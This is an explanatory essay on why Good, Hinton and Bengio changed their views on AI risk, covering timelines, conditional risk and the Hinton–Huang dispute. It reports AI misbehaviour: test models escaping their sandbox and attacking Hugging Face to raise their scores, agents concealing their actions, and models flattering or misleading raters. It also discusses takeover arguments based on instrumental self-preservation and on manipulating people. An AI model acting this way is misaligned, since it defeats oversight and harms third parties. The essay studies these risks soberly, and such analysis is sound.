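# Late-career reversals on AI risk: what it shows when long-immersed researchers change their minds

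## What counts as a reversal on AI risk?

A reversal on AI risk is a substantial, publicly stated change in a person's view of how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is, in either direction. The best-known cases date from 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent decades building the kind of AI now in general use, began to warn that it could escape human control. Some researchers who had worked for years on preventing this became more optimistic. Both groups knew the subject far better than the public did, so their changes of mind might be evidence about the risk itself. The strength of that evidence depends on what changed.

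### The technology and the worry

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that loosely imitates brain tissue. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The weights store what the network has learned. They start out random, and training, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the outputs are right.

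Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units, so that later layers can build on what earlier ones detect, going from edges in a photograph to shapes to faces. In the standard training method, backpropagation, the training program runs an example through the network and measures the error, which is the gap between the output and the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Finally, it adjusts each weight *w* to reduce the error, replacing it with *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. Repeating this over enormous numbers of examples can produce a trained network with billions of weights. Its designers can read every weight but may still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer.

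A large language model, such as GPT-4, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further by trial and error, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post of September 2026, describes three kinds of this further training. The model works through problems with checkable answers, which produces something like reasoning. It carries out tasks with software tools, which turns it into an "agent". It is also rewarded for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict those raters would approve of.

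That last kind of practice belongs to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Bengio points out that the raters' approval is only a stand-in for what people want, and a system can win it by flattering or misleading them. Staying switched on and gaining influence over its surroundings also help a system reach almost any goal, so researchers call these instrumental goals. Training a system to reach ordinary goals may therefore also produce self-preserving behaviour that nobody asked for. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

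Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For a long time the only examples were hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get material that would raise their test scores. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider this the first real-world case, though the immediate harm was limited.

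Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had "gone rogue", saying it had cheated to complete its task. That is a fair point about motive, but it is not very reassuring, since the worry about alignment has always included systems that do what they were told in ways nobody wanted. On the strict definition, the episode was at most a temporary loss of control, because OpenAI eventually noticed and stepped in.

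### The three parts of a view

People in the field often compress their opinion into one number, p(doom), which is a person's overall probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number hides at least two separate judgments. One is the timeline, an estimate of when AI will match or exceed human ability. The other is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that such AI exists. Leaving aside disasters that weaker systems might cause, the relation is a simple product:

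p(doom) = (chance that superhuman AI arrives) × (conditional risk)

A researcher who sees a 10% chance of superhuman AI this century and a conditional risk of 20% has a p(doom) of 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If impressive new systems then persuade her that the chance of superhuman AI is 80%, her p(doom) rises to 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%. Her opinion on whether people could keep such a machine under control has not changed, though a newspaper could fairly report that she is eight times as worried as before.

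Suppose a colleague believed in the 80% all along and also began with a conditional risk of 20%. Years of work on alignment convince him that the problem is easier than he had feared, and he lowers the conditional risk to 2.5%. His p(doom) drops from 16% to 2%. The two researchers have moved in opposite directions, but their lessons are compatible, because hers was about timelines and his was about control. Someone who started where she did and accepted both lessons would go from 10% × 20% to 80% × 2.5%, which is 2% both before and after. Experts can therefore reverse in opposite directions without either side having misread the evidence, if they changed different factors.

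The two factors are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If superhuman AI arrives sooner, there is less time for alignment research, so a shorter timeline can also raise the conditional risk. A probability with a distant deadline can hide a large change. Someone whose forecast for superhuman AI moves from 2090 to 2035 may give nearly the same probability for "this century" but still have good reason to rearrange their working life.

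The third part of a view is what one thinks people should do, which doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Of two people who both put p(doom) at 16%, one may want to halt development, while the other thinks a halt is unenforceable and wants the most careful developers to build advanced AI first. People also change their recommendations for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as leaving an employer or gaining an audience. A new policy position is therefore not in itself a reversal, and neither is voicing in public a worry held privately for years. A change of timeline does count if it greatly alters how dangerous the person thinks AI is, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI can be controlled than a change in conditional risk would be.

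### Building AI and arguing about it

Long experience of AI can mean immersion in building (years spent designing and training AI systems) or immersion in the argument (years spent studying whether and how AI could cause catastrophe). Many people have some of both, since alignment researchers often train models themselves, but most careers focus more on one than the other.

Each form gives its holder a stake in a different conclusion. Builders have staked their reputation, and often their money, on AI being a good thing to have built, so it suits them if the danger is small or far off. For someone who has spent a decade on catastrophic risk, the job, the grants and many of the friendships depend on the danger being real. A builder who warns of danger and a catastrophe specialist who offers reassurance are therefore both speaking against their own interests. Listeners tend to give such statements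 extra weight, much as courts do with admissions.

I think that instinct is sound as far as it goes, though the stakes are messier than this.

A builder who warns that AI could end civilisation is also claiming to have helped create one of the most consequential technologies in history. An alignment researcher who turns optimistic may be saying that alignment research, perhaps including their own, works, and may be paid by a company that sells AI.

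The two kinds of experience also supply different evidence. Builders see firsthand what the systems can do and how fast they improve, which bears mostly on timelines. People immersed in the argument know the proposed remedies and the reasons for expecting a capable system to go wrong, which bear on conditional risk. A builder's astonishment at a new model is therefore expert testimony about timelines and weaker testimony about conditional risk.

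One of two rival accounts of long immersion in a field is that it entrenches a researcher's views. Specialists learn to fit each new result into an old framework, work among people who share it, and have more to lose by admitting error with every year that passes. If this is right, most long-immersed researchers will keep their views whatever happens, and the few who change their minds will have some special reason, such as retirement or a change of employer.

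On the other reading, immersion supplies the evidence that overturns a view. Only someone who has followed a field for decades can tell that a result is unexpected and not just new to the public. If so, reversals should come soon after identifiable surprises, and people with similar experience should tend to change their minds together. Both readings allow for some reversals, so a single dramatic case is not enough to choose between them, and the people who saw the same evidence and kept their views matter just as much as those who changed them.

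### An early case: I. J. Good

Late-career changes of mind about AI predate deep learning. Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

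Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

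The evidence that Good later turned against his opening sentence comes from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat writes that the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award in 1998 and asked him for a biography. Good wrote it in the third person, recalling the 1965 sentence as his words during the Cold War and adding that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

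Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death, having first recalled that Good had changed his mind. The story therefore rests on one unpublished document and one person's recollection, both made public by the same writer, who shared Good's pessimism. Barrat's chapter also makes small errors, giving Good's birth year as 1915 and placing him in Bletchley's Hut 18, whereas Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, gives 1916 and Hut 8. However, Barrat quotes the passage directly, and the two phrases it repeats from the 1965 paper match the original. The change is probably genuine, but the evidence for it is thin, and the passage's own wording ("suspects") is cautious.

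The change was also smaller than the swap of one word suggests, because Good had seen the danger from the start. Good (1959) described machines designing better machines in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, and said the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". The important thing, he said, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper he put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be negative.

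Of the three parts, Good appears to have changed his conditional risk and his recommendation, but not his timeline. His timeline was short from the beginning. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within the century at all, which he thought more likely than not. That range ran out by about 1989, and the 1998 passage doesn't depend on a new date. His conditional risk appears to have risen, since he had once hoped for a docile machine but now expected machines to take over. He also seems to have dropped his recommendation, because in 1965 he wanted the machine early, but in 1998 he offered no plan. The end of the Cold War may have contributed, because a machine that might save humanity is worth a larger gamble when nuclear war looks likely, but that is an inference from his mention of the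 period.

It is also unclear when Good changed his mind. In his December 1993 interview with Banks, he said the 1965 paper grew out of both a psychologist's book on the brain and the Perceptron, an early neural network he had evaluated for IBM. He expressed no regret in that passage, but Banks had not asked whether he had any.

Good's case is not a reversal as defined here, because he never stated the change publicly. It also gives little support to either reading of immersion. Good had worked with early computers and thought about their consequences longer than almost anyone alive, and he evidently could still change his mind. But the reason he gave for the change was rivalry between nations, and a person could reach that conclusion without any experience of neural networks.

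## What did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind about?

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI would match human ability and about whether brains learn better than artificial networks. He had already told a journalist in 2015 that he doubted people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Unlike Good, Hinton announced his change publicly and has given enough interviews for outsiders to date most of it.

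Hinton, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked on neural networks for decades while few people expected them to succeed. He built them partly to find out how the brain works. In 2012 his doctoral students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. He recalled in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that it did far better than the existing technology. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He sold a company to Google for $44 million and worked there for a decade. In May 2023, at 75, he left Google and began to warn about the technology he had helped to build.

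### The record before 2023

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the end of a conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that badly managed AI could cause human extinction. Hinton, the keynote speaker, told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

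Hinton may have taken the word "hopeless" from Bostrom. Earlier at the same meeting, an audience member had told Bostrom that nobody would be able to contain AI, and Bostrom complained that people either thought the problem was hopeless or thought it would solve itself. If Hinton was picking up that remark, he was talking about control, although his explanation was about governments.

Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling" more intelligent ones.

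Most of the worry that made him famous in 2023 is already in this exchange, but without any urgency. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for The New Yorker, says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio transcript from November 2023, that Hinton used to think AI might take 100 years to reach the level it had reached by then. With that much time, he saw little reason to worry. His predictions about narrow tasks were much bolder. In 2016 he predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five or ten years, a forecast that critics still hold against him.

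His timeline had probably begun to shorten before 2023. In a CBS interview that March, partly transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Counted from 2023, the older range runs from 2043 to 2073, so the date he had given Bostrom as the earliest possible falls near the end of it. He also said that he could no longer rule out five years, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

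Hinton was still fairly relaxed in that March interview. When asked whether he shared the concern that much smarter systems could be dangerous, he said, "I do a bit," and turned to what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons. He called the chance of AI wiping out humanity "not inconceivable". Less than six weeks later, he called AI an existential threat and said, "I'm sounding the alarm." He still worked for Google in March, so tact may explain part of the difference.

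### Mortal computation

Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton said in a talk the week he left Google that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain. This was a natural assumption for someone who built networks to understand the brain. If brains were better learners, making networks more like brains should improve them, and networks would remain inferior until someone worked out how brains learn.

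At Google, Hinton tried to make neural networks more like brains in their low use of energy. Digital computers store each weight as an exact string of bits and all perform each multiplication identically, which takes a lot of power. An analog chip can store a weight as an electrical conductance and multiply by applying a voltage, since the current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet on one wire add up. This uses little power, but no two analog chips are exactly alike, so a network has to learn weights that suit the particular chip it runs on.

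Backpropagation works badly on such a chip because it requires an exact description of what each unit did with its inputs. Hinton's Forward-Forward paper of December 2022 proposed an alternative in which the network runs forward on both real and fake examples. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real examples and weakly to the fake ones, so no error signal has to travel back through the layers.

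Hinton called this style of computing "mortal", meaning that what a system has learned is tied to one piece of hardware and is lost with it. Brains are mortal in this sense, but anyone with a file of an ordinary digital network's weights can run it again on new hardware. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton said in the talk that Brown reports. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), in which other researchers extended his method, describes the tradeoff in mortal computation, where the designer may save a substantial amount of energy but can no longer copy the program onto millions of machines.

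His research therefore made him think about the disadvantage of a mortal computer, which is that its knowledge can't be copied to other machines. He came to believe that copying, which lets many machines share what each one learns, matters far more than the energy a mortal computer saves.

### How copies learn together

Suppose that *N* copies of a network start with the same weights *w*, and that each reads a different batch of text. Copy number *i* uses backpropagation to work out *g*ᵢ, its gradient, which is the list of ∂*E*/∂*w* for every weight. The copies then exchange their gradients, and all of them make the same adjustment, based on the average:

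*w* → *w* − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned from all *N* batches although it read only one. This requires digital hardware, because a change to a given weight must have exactly the same effect in every copy. In the radio interview, Hinton gave the example of 10,000 copies. He pointed out that the strengths of the connections in Rothman's brain would be useless to him because no two brains have the same wiring, so people have to put what they know into words.

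Speech is a far slower way to share changes to a network's weights. A network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a complete set of adjustments at the same precision is just as large. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, whatever the language. At that rate, conveying the adjustments would take 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years of nonstop talking. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second would carry them in 40 seconds.

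The obvious objection is that a copy can send far more bits of weights than it has learned. If one copy has read a million words, and English contains at most about 10 bits of information per word after compression, the copy can't have learned more from the text than the 10⁷ bits it contained. That is less than a millionth of the size of the message. At 39 bits per second, a person could convey the same text in about three days.

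This removes most of the 13,000 years, but the copies keep their advantage. Hearing out all 10,000 copies, at three days each, would take about 81 years, and the listener would still have to understand and remember what they said. The copies absorb it all in roughly the time one of them needs to read its own batch. The calculation doesn't account for how much human speech can condense. A good teacher leaves out nearly everything, and a student who already knows the subject can learn the result of a year's work from one sentence. Even so, only a digital network can take in 10,000 people's reading.

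Engineers had already been training networks on many machines at once for years before 2023, and fast sharing would matter little if the copies learned only shallow things. But Hinton was also alarmed because the learning no longer looked shallow to him. According to Analytics Vidhya's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, a summary of his account to the magazine WIRED, he asked Google's language model PaLM to explain a joke he had just made up and was astonished when it clearly explained why it was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* also gives the joke and the sharing of knowledge as the two things that changed his mind.

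Because the joke was new, PaLM could not have memorised its explanation from the training text. It could still have drawn on explanations of similar jokes, since many jokes follow familiar patterns and the internet contains plenty of such explanations. A single joke is also weak evidence, though Hinton was comparing PaLM with decades of earlier programs that could not explain jokes.

He also said in the talk in May that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. If so, backpropagation may pack knowledge into connections more efficiently than the brain's own method does. But the models were also trained on vastly more text than any person could read. Children still learn much more from each word they encounter, since they master a language from a tiny fraction of that text. Hinton's conclusion that digital learning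 is superior is therefore strongest where data is plentiful and weaker where it is scarce.

### What moved and what stayed

Of the three parts of Hinton's view on AI risk, his timeline changed the most, by several decades. Along with it, he changed his mind about the relative power of brains and machines. His fear of political misuse and his doubt about whether people could control AI were the same in 2015 as in 2023.

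Hinton gave no figure for his conditional risk before 2023, so it is hard to establish whether that rose as well, but there is some reason to think it did. In October 2023, at an event described in University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said of digital intelligences, "My guess is that they will take over," adding that he hoped he was wrong. That is stronger than "not inconceivable". The new premise also strengthens the old doubt. If less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones, a wide gap in intelligence is presumably more dangerous than a narrow one, and machines that pool their learning could open a wide gap quickly.

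By 2023, Hinton had doubted for at least eight years that people could control AI, and he had gone on building it because he thought the problem belonged to another generation. His reversal is an expert's testimony that the technology arrived earlier and learns more powerfully than he expected, not a discovery that it is uncontrollable. He claimed no such expertise on control. In the radio interview he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and said that other people had talked about them much more.

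### From better learners to danger

A machine could learn better than people and still do nothing but answer their questions. To get from superior learning to a takeover, Hinton's argument needs several more premises:

1. Digital systems will go on to exceed human intelligence, and will not level off once they have absorbed what people have written.
2. People will give these systems goals and let them choose their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal.
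3. The systems will adopt gaining control as a subgoal.
4. Nobody will have found a reliable way to prevent this.
5. People will neither contain the systems nor stop building them.

To support the first premise, Hinton told his Toronto audience that networks would learn more as developers added video to their training, and would learn faster if they could handle physical objects. For the second, he argues that an assistant is of little use if it can't work out intermediate steps for itself, such as getting to an airport in order to travel to the United States.

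The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Control is an instrumental goal, and Hinton expects a capable system to notice its usefulness quickly and try to gain it. But a subgoal can be useful in general without being worth pursuing in a particular case. The traveller needs an airport but has no reason to take over an airline. A system with a modest task, or one trained to keep within limits, might never find seizing control worthwhile. In 2026 Hinton pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together and concealed what they were doing. The episode is evidence that agents form subgoals their makers would have forbidden, but it is weaker evidence that those subgoals will include control itself.

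On the fourth premise, Hinton told Rothman that nobody knew how to give AI goals that would keep it from ever wanting to take over. He has since refined the point. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people had wanted a better world to live in and that removing them was not part of the plan. Hinton said greater intelligence might therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being, but at present "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." On this account, an AI that understands its instructions but is indifferent to the people who gave them is a greater danger than one that misunderstands them.

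On containment, Hinton expects much smarter systems to persuade people to do what the systems cannot do themselves. "If you can manipulate people, you can invade a building in Washington" without going there, he said in May 2023. He also does not expect anyone to stop building these systems, because companies and countries are competing and the medical benefits are large.

His discovery about shared learning strongly supports the first premise but has little bearing on the second, third and fourth. Its bearing on the fifth is mixed. A digital system that has copied itself elsewhere is hard to switch off. But copying also lets people run the same system through thousands of test situations, examine every weight, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, which nobody can do with a brain. A mortal computer would offer fewer of these safeguards, but it also couldn't copy itself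 elsewhere.

### What he has recommended since 2023

In November 2023 Hinton had no remedy. He told Rothman that campaigners against climate change could at least say what the solution looked like, but about AI he said, "I have no advice." By 2025 he was comparing AI to a "cute tiger cub", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). By then he was also proposing that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was far more capable than they were.

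The proposal grew out of his remark at the Royal Society. The mother and baby had been his one exception to the rule that the less intelligent don't control the more intelligent, and he repeated the example to Lazarus in The Spectator as the only one he knew. In 2015 he used it to show how unusual such control is, but ten years later it had become his model for human survival. In One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, he similarly calls a benevolent superintelligence the only hope.

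Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct, and evolution took a very long time to produce it in mothers. It also wouldn't leave people in charge, since a mother responds to her baby's cries but decides where they live. Hinton seems to accept this. In the interview that Ma reports, he said that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". Loss of control as defined earlier requires systems that act against people's interests, so this outcome wouldn't qualify, but people would have no means of correcting the system if it stopped being benevolent.

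His recent recommendations are more conventional. In September 2026, after a closed-door briefing for senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test AI models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration makes drug companies prove a medicine is safe before selling it. He says regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In an open letter in October, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

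Hinton still uses AI. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese article on an interview he gave on 6 October, says that he discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT. Within minutes, GPT designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, which would once have taken about a week. In the same interview, he said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risks.

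Rothman reported in 2023 that Hinton did not regret his work. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Alpañés (2026) writes that Hinton now regrets it to some extent and no longer quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem. In the same piece, Hinton insisted that he was "not a doomer" and put the chance of destruction at 1%, although he usually says 10 to 20%.

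TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* took its headline in November 2026 from Hinton's remark that never developing AI might have been better. He had said almost the same to Rothman three years earlier, comparing AI to fossil fuels, without which people would have been far more primitive but perhaps safer. Both times he questioned whether developing AI was worth the risk, but he didn't suggest that anyone could now stop it.

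### The radiologists and Jensen Huang

The best-known attack on Hinton's judgment came in September 2026 from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most large AI models. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," Huang said on Ezra Klein's podcast (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *We’re creating alien beings*). He also said that Hinton's usual estimate of the risk was "not grounded on science" and that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

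Huang's main example was Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news portal. Hinton had said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years." He advised people to stop training radiologists at once. He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

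Hinton's advice was bad even on the longer deadline. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies the labour market for doctors, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the US had grown by about 10% in ten years and that there was still "a huge shortage". Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, writes that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than its size would suggest. That figure is less relevant because technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

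Hinton's mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. The economist Joshua Gans was in the room in 2016 and recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the argument compelling at the time. When he and his colleagues examined it for their book *Prediction Machines*, they found five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least for some time. These included choosing which image to take, using images during a procedure and overruling the machine. Huang makes a similar distinction, and in the Chinese report he grants that AI now analyses scans better than people can. If he is right, Hinton's technical forecast came true, but his conclusion about jobs did not follow from it.

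Hinton has conceded that his prediction about radiologists was partly wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This clarification makes his claim about image analysis defensible, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if analysing images was nearly all they did.

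"All of his predictions" is an exaggeration. Hinton backed neural networks for decades against the prevailing opinion, and they became the dominant approach to AI. He has also misjudged timing in both directions, expecting too much too soon in radiology and far too little from general AI. A critic can fairly call his dates unreliable, but his record does not suggest that he habitually exaggerates what AI will do.

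The radiology case is more troubling for the structure of his argument. In 2016 he reasoned that because machines would be better at a task, they would displace the people who did it, and the steps he left out turned out to matter. His argument about takeover also moves from machines that learn better to machines that displace people. He has supplied more of the intermediate steps this time, but the step from machines adopting useful subgoals to machines trying to take control is open to the same kind of doubt.

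In his reply to Huang, which Constantin takes from a Guardian interview, Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that only a few years earlier, most people would have considered AI agents that slip out of control and communicate among themselves to be fiction, and that "it's all happened."

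The bus comparison is right that a danger doesn't have to be likely to be worth avoiding, and most passengers would stay off at 1% too. But it assumes that somebody has inspected the bus to estimate the risk. Huang objects that nobody has derived the figure from research, and Hinton agrees with him on that narrow point, having told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his own amount to a "wild guess".

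## What did Yoshua Bengio change his mind about?

Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton, mainly changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Until 2023 he expected it to take decades or centuries, which would leave other people plenty of time to make it safe. He then concluded that it might take only five years. His two accounts of this change, written in 2023 and 2026, are not entirely consistent.

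Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He founded Mila, the city's AI research institute, and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) told him he was the only key figure in deep learning who had stayed entirely in universities. He therefore had a smaller financial stake in AI than most of his peers, although he had once advised Microsoft (Fortune, 2023). His stake was mostly his reputation and his sense of having done something useful.

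### The 2023 essay

Bengio posted the longer account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, on his blog in August 2023. He began by correcting the BBC, which had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he had never used that word. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around bringing something good to society.

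His research career started in 1986, and he spent most of it looking for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence, as the laws of physics explain motion. He gave little thought to harmful uses because the results fell so far short of human ability. When companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to work on its social effects, such as discrimination, and on ethical guidelines.

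He then read a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines pursuing imperfectly specified objectives could escape human control. Bengio wrote that he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not absorbed emotionally what it meant for his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course and that existential dangers would matter only in the distant future.

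He gave three reasons for having believed this. The systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening. Society would gain large benefits long before human-level AI arrived. Human-level AI was also so far off that it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. All three reasons depended on a long timeline, so one surprise about the pace of progress could undermine them all.

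When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still far from reasoning well. Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. By the time he wrote the essay, he expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", or between 2028 and 2043. He had previously imagined it would take at least about 20 years.

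### Why the remaining distance looked short

Mastery of language alone would not justify such a large change, and Bengio was also thinking about what ChatGPT lacked. Psychologists call fast, intuitive judgment "system 1" and slow, deliberate reasoning "system 2". A basic neural network resembles system 1 because it passes numbers through its layers once to produce an answer, however hard the question is. Deliberate reasoning means working in steps, keeping track of intermediate results and noticing when they conflict.

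Bengio had been trying for almost a decade to add this ability to deep learning. He started from his work on attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most at each step, and which became the basis of large language models. For over two years before the essay, he had also been developing a new way to train large networks, which he thought might bridge the system 2 gap.

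He therefore knew of a promising way to supply what he saw as the main missing piece. GPT-4, released in March 2023, suggested that scaling up might be another. It reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, and Bengio thought its makers had probably just added computing power and trained it for longer or on better data, without changing anything fundamental. If, for example, scaling up had a 50% chance of closing the gap within 20 years and a new method had an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%.

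Bengio's guess may be too optimistic, because inventors tend to be hopeful about their own inventions. He had described another problem himself in 2018, when he told Ford that AI research was like climbing a hill and seeing more hills from the top, so nobody could say how many breakthroughs remained. If so, closing the system 2 gap might only reveal another gap. But his guess has held up fairly well so far, since companies soon found a training method that improved models' reasoning.

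He based the step from human-level to superhuman AI on Hinton's argument that digital computers can share what they learn. His concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. In March he was the first signatory of an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. At the end of May he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

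In the essay, Bengio says he reached his conclusion about control after deciding to sign the first letter. As he read more about AI safety, he realised that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had already shortened his timeline, and this led him back to a question he had been content to leave to others.

### What he had said before

Earlier interviews confirm that ChatGPT went against Bengio's expectations. In 2012, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, adding, "But ask me again in 10 years." In Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he said that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress. His test for language understanding was whether a machine could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and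 he said, "We are still far from that."

Two years later he told Ford that a computer that reads large amounts of text has difficulty getting at the meaning of words unless it can link them to images or objects. ChatGPT learned mostly from text, yet it could pass something close to the test he had set in 2016. So his surprise in 2023 was real, and it concerned a specific claim he had already made.

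The range of "decades to centuries" is harder to confirm. When Ford asked for a date, Bengio refused to give one, saying that "we have no clue" and that it would not be in the next few years. The later range seems to describe his attitude fairly, but he had avoided giving it as a forecast. He had also been underestimating the field for some time before ChatGPT. In the same interview, he listed several advances that had surprised him, including image captions in 2014 that he would have called impossible a year earlier.

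The essay is less reliable on his involvement with AI safety, which began well before he read Russell's book. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (January 2015) counted him among the researchers who were not worried. But *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (May 2015), a blog post, listed him, Hinton and LeCun as signatories of an open letter on research priorities for AI. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum discussion of the 2016 interview, a doctoral student in his lab wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue".

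In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that the discussions of safe AI "left a strong impression" and that Russell's presentation was "pretty inspiring". He agreed that he had thought less about the subject before. He also objected to a proposed principle that developers should be able to assure an AI's alignment with human values, because perfect alignment might not be possible.

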